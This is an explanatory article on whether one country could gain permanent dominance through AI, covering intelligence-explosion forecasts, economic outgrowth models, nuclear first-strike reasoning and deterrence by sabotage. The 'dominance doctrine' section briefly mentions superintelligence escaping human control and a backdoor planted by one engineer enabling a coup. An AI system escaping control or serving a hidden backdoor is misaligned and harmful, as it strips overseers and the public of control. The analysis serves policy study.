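# Permanent national AI dominance and what it would mean for people in other countries

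## What would it mean for one country to dominate the world through AI for good?

Permanent national AI dominance is a hypothetical situation in which one country's AI makes it so much stronger than all others that none of them can resist it or catch up, and nothing foreseeable would change this. No country is in this position now, but some AI researchers and company heads expect AI to make it possible within years. The US government has publicly named "dominance" in AI as its goal. The United States and China are the only plausible candidates at present, and most people are citizens of neither.

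### The technology

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI systems at a given time. To train one, a company runs a very large computation over text, images and other data on many thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips. It then needs more of these chips to run the system for users. Few firms design such chips and even fewer can make the best ones, so a government with authority over those firms can influence who builds frontier AI. It usually does this through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before they sell certain goods abroad. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, which it has changed often, to limit which chips and chipmaking machines Chinese buyers can get.

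Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual task. It does not exist yet, but American statements from late 2026 can mislead readers about this. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that US documents would from now on call AI "super intelligence" (Stan 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*), so when he speaks of leading in superintelligence, he means leading in AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal writes that AI that far surpasses humans could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving with size, as many leaders of the frontier companies believe they will. He adds that other researchers are more sceptical.

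An intelligence explosion would be a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives figures for the current pace of AI progress. The computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and the AI company Anthropic informally estimates that refinements after training add roughly another factor of three. Together, these amount to effective growth of more than thirtyfold a year, while the world's total research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI does as much of the thinking as human researchers do, total research effort would start to grow much faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse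 think it likely that a century's worth of technological progress would then take less than ten years. They grant that the speed-up would be uneven, large in mathematics and computer science and smaller wherever research has to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

The explosion is an extrapolation from growth rates that are themselves estimates of what has already happened. There are early signs of the mechanism, though they fall well short of AI doing most of the work of developing new AI. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI systems at his company had increasingly helped to develop their successors since about that summer.

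### From a lead to a singleton

A country can be ahead in AI to very different degrees, and politicians use the word "dominance" for most of them. In the mildest case, its companies have the best models. Foreigners can rent those models, imitate them or use slightly worse ones, and the leading country's army is no stronger until somebody turns the models into effective weapons and plans.

Hegemony is a stronger position, in which a state sets rules that others usually follow because refusing would harm them, though they still could refuse. Britain's situation is something like this. *The Two Empires of AI*, an essay by the British politician Tugendhat and the technology entrepreneur Ahlberg, gives the example of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Its staff work in King's Cross, but under American corporate governance, and in a crisis American export controls would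 apply to what they make. This makes Britain seriously dependent on the United States, but it could, at some expense, fund a rival, buy from elsewhere or join with other countries in the same position.

A decisive strategic advantage goes beyond hegemony. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "a level of technological and other advantages" great enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The holder might be a state, a company or an AI system. How large the advantage must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 but might not be enough today. A state that could ruin its rivals but would be ruined in return has no decisive advantage over them, so second-strike capability, the ability to launch a devastating nuclear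 attack after suffering one, matters a great deal.

The far end of the scale is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. This agency need not be a national state. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and even a moral code that everyone comes to enforce on everyone else. A world republic in which all adults vote would therefore be a singleton without any national dominance. A country could also dominate without forming a singleton, if it held a decisive strategic advantage but left other countries alone. Bostrom thinks one attraction of a good singleton is that, if people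 created it early enough, it could stop a single state from getting a decisive technological lead and using it to harm or plunder the rest.

A country is dominant in the strict sense only once it has a decisive strategic advantage, because people living under a hegemon can still resist. Polarity is a looser notion that concerns only the number of leading powers. A unipolar world has one, which may be a hegemon or something stronger, and a multipolar world has several that can check each other.

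To call dominance permanent is to claim that no one could later undo it. Bostrom writes that when a single state goes bad, competitors ordinarily overtake it, neighbours intervene, some of its people leave, ideas and inventions arrive from abroad, and better-run societies serve as a model for reformers. None of these would work under a bad singleton, because nothing would exist outside it. He thinks a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within, and that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up. A state of affairs that no foreseeable process would undo is called lock-in. Evidence that a state could defeat all rivals in 2035 would therefore not be enough to show permanent dominance, which also requires evidence that rivals two generations later could do nothing about it.

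A state's dominance depends on its capabilities, regardless of how it uses them. Domination, in moral philosophy, means being subject to a power that can interfere with you as it pleases, even if it never does. A dominant state might be generous for a century, but whether the people under it would still have a complaint is a moral question that facts about capability cannot settle.

### Who would be outside

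Outsiders are the people who are not citizens of the dominant state and have no vote in it. Of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive, about 350 million live in the United States and about 1.4 billion in China. About 96% of humanity would therefore be outsiders if the United States were dominant, and about 83% if China were. These figures are slightly off in both directions because they count residents rather than citizens. China's citizens do not choose their national leaders in competitive elections, so the line between insider and outsider there would depend less on voting than on law, language and the government's need for support at home.

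The word "state" is similarly unclear, because private firms build frontier AI in the United States. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024, and he thinks such firms could cut weaker countries off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. The firms' relations with their own government are also unsettled. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its model in operations in Iran. "American dominance" could therefore mean dominance by the elected government, by a company or by a faction that had taken control of either. In the last two cases, most Americans would have almost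 as little power as people in other countries.

### What governments say they want

The US government has stated its aim of technological dominance in official documents. In the epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration's reason, given on the government's web page for the plan, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards" and reap the economic and security benefits. In a statement that the White House (2025) released with the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he wanted to ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology". In November 2025 Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), in which he described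 "a race for global technology dominance" and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, though the order sets up a computing platform for federal science.

These passages are about standards, market share and scientific output, which amount to hegemony. The words "unchallenged" and "maintain" go further, as do Trump's remarks in 2026. In Ireland in September he said he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Nine days later, at the United Nations, he repeated the point and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Republic World's *Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence*. In November he threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, saying China would take the centres. He also said that he and the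 Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but did not specify them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). On 4 December he described the chip as the most powerful weapon in the world, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Трамп назвал микрочип самой мощной техникой в мире* (2026). He has not said what "wins" means. He also does not propose that America act entirely alone. In November the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration on protecting technology and supply chains, as Hindustan Times reported in *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*.

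China's leaders describe their aims differently. In July 2026 Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has offered developing countries help with AI and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Xi is disavowing sole dominance, and other countries have reason to welcome his offers. But one would expect this position from the country in second place, whose influence grows with every government that builds on its open models. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of becoming a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Segal describes a decade of policy meant to get technologies such as AI to the Chinese armed forces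 faster. Neither government's statements are good evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage.

### Where the two countries stand

In late 2026 the United States leads in AI and China is second. Most observers would roughly agree with Trump that "there really is no third place". Segal gives the United States about 75% of the world's performance in AI chip clusters as of May 2025 and China 15%; in 2024 the United States had forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. The gap in talent looks narrower, since China trains nearly half of the world's top researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented. Tugendhat and Ahlberg explain the lack of other contenders by arguing that only these two countries combine elite researchers, energy at scale and deep finance. The Gulf states have the money and energy but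 lack the researchers, while Britain has the researchers but not enough money or energy. Middle powers, meaning states such as Japan, India and the larger EU members that have real economic or technical weight but do not lead in AI, are looking for parts of the supply chain where they would be hard to replace. The United States has a large lead over China in computing, at five to one, but China has nuclear weapons and can still refuse its demands.

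### The dominance doctrine

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, define the "dominance doctrine" as a prediction, not a policy: the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. They criticize the race this doctrine encourages, and one of them, Andrea Miotti, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

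The prediction has three steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, so progress no longer depends on the number of human experts and a small lead grows into an insurmountable one. The leading country then uses its AI for military purposes. Amadori and colleagues list drone swarms, cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, defences against nuclear missiles and explosive growth in factory output. Finally, the country uses the resulting advantage to shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force, which makes its position permanent.

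Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. In both cases, the follower will reach the leader's present level in six months unless something stops it. Acceleration, the first step, therefore gives the leader only a temporary advantage, and the leader needs the second and third steps to make it permanent. If the leader could not or would not convert its advantage into usable force within those six months, the follower might reach that level too.

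The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. People who expect superintelligence to escape human control largely agree with the doctrine about speed, but they think no country would win. Amadori and colleagues doubt that a victorious state, especially a democracy, would remain stable internally, because whoever controlled the system, perhaps through a backdoor inserted by one engineer, could carry out a "snap coup". Some adherents hope for a milder course, in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead and then negotiates limits on AI with everyone else from a position of strength. That hope rests on the argument that a democracy should win because an autocracy might win otherwise.

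### If AI spreads slowly

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, rather than suddenly. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products, and they hold that adoption can go no faster than organisations, habits and laws change. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, because people are more cautious. Amadori and colleagues classify such views as a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over more and more human work without giving any one actor the military means to defeat all the others.

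If this is right, the upper half of the scale is out of reach for the foreseeable future. There would be time for technological diffusion, the spread of a technology through trade, copying, spying and migration, and a country that used AI well could do better than the one that invented it. Segal says many middle powers are betting on this. Hegemony would still be possible, and it would give the leading country the power to set terms or cut off supply. Outsiders would then have to worry about dependence, which is a familiar problem with known remedies.

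The slow view seems strongest on the wider economy and weakest on the AI companies themselves. A hospital may need twenty years to reorganise around a new technology, but an intelligence explosion would need only a few laboratories to adopt their own products, and they adopt faster than anyone else. The sceptics' argument is strong again on military power, because turning the laboratories' results into it takes factories, field tests and trained soldiers. Segal writes that the middle powers' bet would fail if building models continues to require colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and the models learn to improve themselves rapidly, because the followers would then never catch up.

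## Could one country's economy outgrow all the others combined?

A country could become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew until it made up nearly all of world output. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, could probably do this, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

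### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. If all countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and after a century of equal growth it would still be about eight times as large.

Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include the automation of both mental and physical work, would change this. Today a country can spend its output on more machines, but it cannot buy more people, and each extra machine adds less output without more people to run it. With AGI it could also buy labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest. Reinvestment alone would make growth fast but steady. Growth would keep accelerating if the AI systems and robots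 also did research, because each round of investment would then improve technology too. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up significantly.

He illustrates the acceleration with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k is a constant for how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the leader initially grows at 2% a year and the follower at 1%.

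| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 49.5 | 200 | 2.0 | 99% |

The follower has not become poorer. Its output has almost doubled, while the leader's has grown a hundredfold.

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth up to some physical limit. That limit matters because the leader gains much of its advantage near the end, when its output doubles in three months. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of world output. At today's 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both followed the same path until output doubled every two years, that 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, making the leader's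 economy 128 times as large. He finds it plausible that output could double in weeks at the limits of technology. Once the leader reached those limits and stopped growing, though, the others would catch up, unless it had used its lead to take something they could not copy, such as resources in space.

### Why the leader needs half the world

The equation treats each country as self-contained. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy would, so the size of the trading bloc is what matters. The United States has about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson also doubts that the United States could reach a majority of world output by bargaining, because a country that would shrink in relative terms without trade lacks the leverage to demand most of the gains from it. A country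 or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output for the argument to work in its favour.

He considers it quite plausible that AI would take the United States past half of world output, and suggests a figure of about 70%. He bases this on Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3, and multiplying the American side by eight makes it 8 to 3, or a 72% share. The same method would take China from about 20% to two thirds. But Britain is a single case, and not a very close analogy. Its rise took four centuries, much longer than the industrial revolution, and it never came near half of world output. A country with a small share can multiply it by eight without reducing other countries' shares much, but in the American case everyone else's share would have to fall from 75% to 28%.

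A bloc could have a majority sooner. Davidson adds up the United States (25%), the European Union (15%), Japan (4%), Britain (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%), which makes 50.5%. On these rounded figures, the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left. A bare majority also gives a much smaller advantage than a large one. If two blocs start with 51% and 49% and follow the equation above, the larger one reaches 90% only after its output has grown almost 200-fold, compared with eightfold for a leader that starts with two thirds.

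Members of such a bloc might also worry that some of them would later be left behind. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the winners could do the same to the other 25, so people who foresee this might prefer that no bloc ever forms. He thinks this fear might not be enough to stop them, because they might take the risk or use AI to make a hard-to-break promise never to split. He finds it more convincing that a common ideology might hold the bloc together, or that a single country's government could prevent its own regions from breaking away. A government's power over its own regions would not protect its allies, however. The United States accounts for about half of the bloc's output, so once Japan and Germany had helped it to outgrow China, they would depend on American goodwill to avoid being outgrown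 themselves.

### What the leader cannot make for itself

Output in the equation is a single quantity, but real economies need particular goods, and no country makes all of them. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the company knows before making more chips.

Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be expensive. He imagines that the United States has more than half of world output and stops trading, and that output everywhere then falls to a third of its previous level. The United States would still have more than half of world output, so it could still outgrow the rest of the world. It could threaten to stop trading to get a deal that avoided the loss for everyone but kept it ahead, or it could withdraw from trade gradually. If its output doubled every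 year, it would recover from a threefold fall in less than two years.

The example only works if all the economies shrink by about the same proportion. If a leader with 60% of world output fell to a fifth of its former size while the others fell to a third, its share would drop to 47% and it would no longer be on course to outgrow them. Suppliers with a monopoly can also hold out for a good price. If another country is six months away from comparable AI, ASML can turn down a poor offer and wait, so the leader might have to give up much of the gain it needed to outgrow the others. It could try to build its own chipmaking machines with help from ASML's suppliers, but this would probably take months as well, however good its AI.

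Davidson also calculates how fast a single company would have to grow to outgrow the world. He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that had $1 trillion of it and nine months before a rival caught up in AI would need to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. He expects a doubling time of about a year just after AGI arrives and would bet against monthly doubling at that stage. He later judged this more plausible, because the company's AI could improve much further before the race to build factories was decided.

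### Copying

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leading country has to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt technology that already existed.

AI companies already copy one another. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing how the model's performance improved as it used more computation to answer. According to Davidson, even this graph made similar systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek then developed its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its answers, and anyone who obtains a new robot can take it apart to study how it works.

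The leading country's companies would have strong reasons to let this continue. AI can design a better robot, but somebody has to build it, and most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American companies would make a lot of money by having their AI direct German workers in German factories. The robots would then be in Germany, where they would help build the next generation. Each sale would benefit the American company that made it but reduce the lead of the United States as a whole. For the country to outgrow the rest of the world combined, its government would have to forbid deals that made the country richer, and risk losing the customers to Chinese companies.

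Davidson doubts that today's United States would do this. Many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies, especially since it would make Americans poorer too. He thinks such an effort would most probably come from the United States and its allies together. They might try to outgrow authoritarian countries and extend their export controls from chips to AGI. If China led in AI, it could do the same with its own partners. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try, using obedient AI to run the government and block the trades.

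### If no human knows the secrets

Some people who expect a very fast intelligence explosion think copying the leading country's technology would be too slow to matter. Suppose AI made technological progress in that country a hundred times faster. The country would advance as far in six months as it now does in fifty years. Foreign engineers who took one of its machines apart would still work at human speed, and by the time they understood the machine, it would be obsolete.

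Leaks might also stop. Many people in AI companies now know valuable secrets, and any of them can talk, change jobs or spy. If AI systems did all the research, no human would need to know how the newest technology worked, so foreign intelligence services would have no one with that knowledge to recruit. The leader's AI would probably also be better at keeping hackers out.

This argument is strong if the followers have only human engineers. But they would probably have AI too, either their own or rented from the leader's companies, and it would speed up copying as well as invention. Copiers also start with an advantage, because they know the thing can be done and may have an example of it. Spying is probably a small part of how technology spreads. Companies reveal more by selling products and publishing results, and they would keep doing so as long as it was profitable and their government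 allowed it.

The leader's AI progress would slow down at some point, and the followers' AI would then catch up. The followers would have time to build their own factories and robots if the leader still needed years to build its new ones, but probably not if the leader's factories doubled every month or two. Nobody has built such a factory, so there is no good evidence on how fast they could multiply.

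### How far behind the followers are now

There is better evidence on how fast AI models themselves spread. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compares the best closed models, which users can reach only through their owners, with the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It scores them on an index that combines results from many tests. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. In May 2026, it found a gap of four months for models released since January. That gap was 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

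The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning with photographs of furniture assembly, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model for cyber capabilities is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

These lags are strong evidence that no country yet has an insurmountable lead in AI models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, despite American limits on chips, and people in any country can download them. But a lag of a few months would matter much more if progress sped up. If progress were a hundred times faster, the leader would make about 33 years of progress, at today's rate, in four months.

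If a company kept its best model for its own research, comparisons of released models would understate its lead. A country that downloads a model also needs chips to run many copies of it, and the United States has far more of these chips than China. The companies that publish open-weight models could stop at any time, or their governments could make them stop.

### RAND's model of economic advantage

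*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AGI fades and when it grows. Sytsma defines a leader's economic advantage as decisive once feedbacks within the economy have widened it so far that, barring a large outside shock, the follower could not feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. He does not claim that the leader could coerce anyone or that its position would be permanent.

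The model has two blocs and follows the gaps between them in technology, in the use of AI, in hardware and, in some versions, in other capital. If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has worn off, the technology gap changes as follows:

change in technology gap per year = λ × technology gap + β × gap in AI use

The coefficient β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it. If λ is negative, the technology gap tends to close as the follower copies. With λ at −0.14, half of the gap would disappear in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λ is positive, better AI helps build still better AI and the gap widens, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

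A lead can also grow when λ is negative. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use improves the AI. If these two effects together are strong enough, they outweigh copying. A shortage of hardware slows this process, but the leader can spend its higher income on more chips and data centres, so the shortage may hold back the follower more than the leader.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years and counted how often its income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, which would require it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The leader reached that gap in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. The blocs converged in 20% to 24%. In the rest, the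 lead lasted but grew slowly, and after twenty years the leader's income was on average about 30% higher than the follower's. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had little effect on how often the blocs converged.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap. That is partly because Sytsma drew λ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so more than 60% of all runs included an explosion by assumption. A rough calculation from his figures suggests that nearly 80% of the runs with an explosion reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the runs without one. Someone who thinks an explosion unlikely should therefore expect far fewer extreme outcomes than he found. The upper value of 0.50 is also partly a guess, because he assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software would survive copying by others.

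An explosion would also make it much harder for followers to stop the leader from pulling far ahead. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its research and hardware expansion once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. Medium-strength measures prevented the hundredfold gap in about two thirds of the cases without an explosion, but only 6% of the cases with one. Acting earlier helped more.

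The model leaves out ordinary trade between the blocs, which is where Davidson expects much of the copying to happen. It also keeps the rate of copying constant however far apart the blocs are. Sytsma notes that if a larger gap made catching up easier, the gap might become very large but would stop growing.

### Why most economists expect less

Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace people in every kind of work. He says this assumption is uncommon in economics, where researchers typically assume that technology on balance complements human labour. If people remain necessary for part of the work, more AI brings diminishing returns. A drug company with a million AI chemists would still have to find patients for its trials and wait to see whether they got better.

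This gives economists a reason to doubt that growth would accelerate much, but it isn't conclusive. When Sytsma relaxes the assumption, a decisive advantage remains possible, but wider use of AI affects income less while people still do much of the work. The objection is a bigger problem for Davidson's argument, which requires growth to keep accelerating until output doubles every couple of years or faster. If people remained a bottleneck, a larger economy would not automatically grow faster than a smaller one, and the United States would need some other way to get from a quarter of world output to more than half.

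## Could AI give one country military power that no other could resist?

A country might dominate the rest of the world with better weapons even if its economy never outgrew the rest of the world's. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons. Several specialists in nuclear strategy doubt that such a lead would be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they can take little reassurance from these doubts.

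### Why a short lead might be decisive

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided weapons and better sensors.

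Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a similar lead much faster. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, two or three years would bring 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq. Robot factories would then build the new weapons in enormous numbers. If the intelligence explosion were very fast, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, because superhuman hacking could shut down an opponent's forces before anyone had built new weapons.

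The coalition's lead, however, was in equipment its soldiers already had and knew how to use. The political scientist James Fearon points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a lead in AI is at first only a lead in designs, which take time to become usable weapons. The size of the lead also matters. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI but not over one whose AI is only slightly behind. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

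### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to take away a state's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all the state's nuclear weapons at once, disable the systems its leaders would use to order retaliation, or intercept the missiles the state fired back.

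Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean is vast and noisy, radar barely works underwater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but the attacker would have to locate every submarine at the same time. A single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Missile launchers that move by road are a more promising target, because AI is good at searching large numbers of images. Their owner can respond with decoys, netting over roads or faster driving, none of which requires advanced AI.

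Disabling the command system might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to launch a response automatically. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most likely way for AI to make a difference here, but he finds them the hardest to assess. Missile defence is difficult because decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. He says the United States is discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

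If a first strike left a rival with 200 warheads, and the attacker's defences stopped each one independently with the same probability, the chance of stopping them all would be that probability raised to the power of 200.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

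For the attacker to have a 99% chance of losing no city, its defence could miss only about one warhead in 20,000. Real failures would probably not be independent, because one overlooked flaw could disable the whole defence. If there were a 1% chance of such a flaw and the defence otherwise worked perfectly, an average of two warheads would again get through. But the attacker would have a 99% chance of escaping unharmed and a 1% chance of being hit by all 200. Nobody could know in advance which case was closer to the truth, since a full test would require a nuclear war.

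*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the attacker's decision. A first strike is worthwhile only if

π × V > (1 − π) × D + I

where π is the probability of disarming the rival, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attempt. If retaliation would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good, the attacker would have to be more than 99% sure of success, even if the attempt itself cost nothing.

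Strategists disagree about the value of a first strike that destroys most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academics in the field think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would matter little, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long assumed that losing twenty cities is much worse than losing two. If that assumption is right, AI could strengthen a leading state's threats well before it made a perfect first strike possible.

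### What would change the sceptics' minds

Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's wealth but still cannot force it to do much. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker. So even a country that outgrew the world economy could not conquer a nuclear power through wealth alone.

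Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND named the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons" as one of five hard security problems that AGI might cause. Fearon thinks the sudden appearance of such weapons is too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Coates also concludes in a forthcoming manuscript that a decisive advantage is unlikely, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to be met.

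All of this assumes that the weaker side has time to respond. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than rivals can adapt, and Lalwani accepts that a very fast intelligence explosion could change their conclusion. A leading country that covered the ocean with sensors would give others years of warning, but they might not notice if its AI merely got much better at analysing existing data. In a partial precedent, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for some of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

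A thought experiment published by OpenAI considers how quickly such a gap could open. It supposes that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines entered service, the science would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's life. In June 2026, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argued that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then afford to build what a disarming strike requires, while countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

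These scenarios are speculative, but they weaken the sceptics' argument from past experience. A country can put up netting in weeks, but it needs decades to develop a new class of submarine. The sceptics are probably right about the next few years, and probably about later years too if AI progress stays gradual. If progress became much faster, the leading country might become able to disarm a rival. Even then, it would have to risk its own cities on an untested system, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when it alone had nuclear weapons.

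### Would rivals wait?

A state that expected a rival to gain the power to disarm it would have a reason to act first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such action could keep the peace. If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project because they would fear that the country would either dominate them or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Since every leading country would expect this, none would dare to bid for sole control. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI powers.

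Sabotage would start with spying and secret interference in the training of AI models. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, then to missile strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect missile strikes to be unnecessary, because data centres are so vulnerable to other attacks. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and would not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that a well-resourced adversary could probably stop work at a data centre almost at once.

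For MAIM to remain stable, countries would have to know what kinds of project their rivals would attack and how the conflict might escalate. They would also have to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps through inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can do this. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets.

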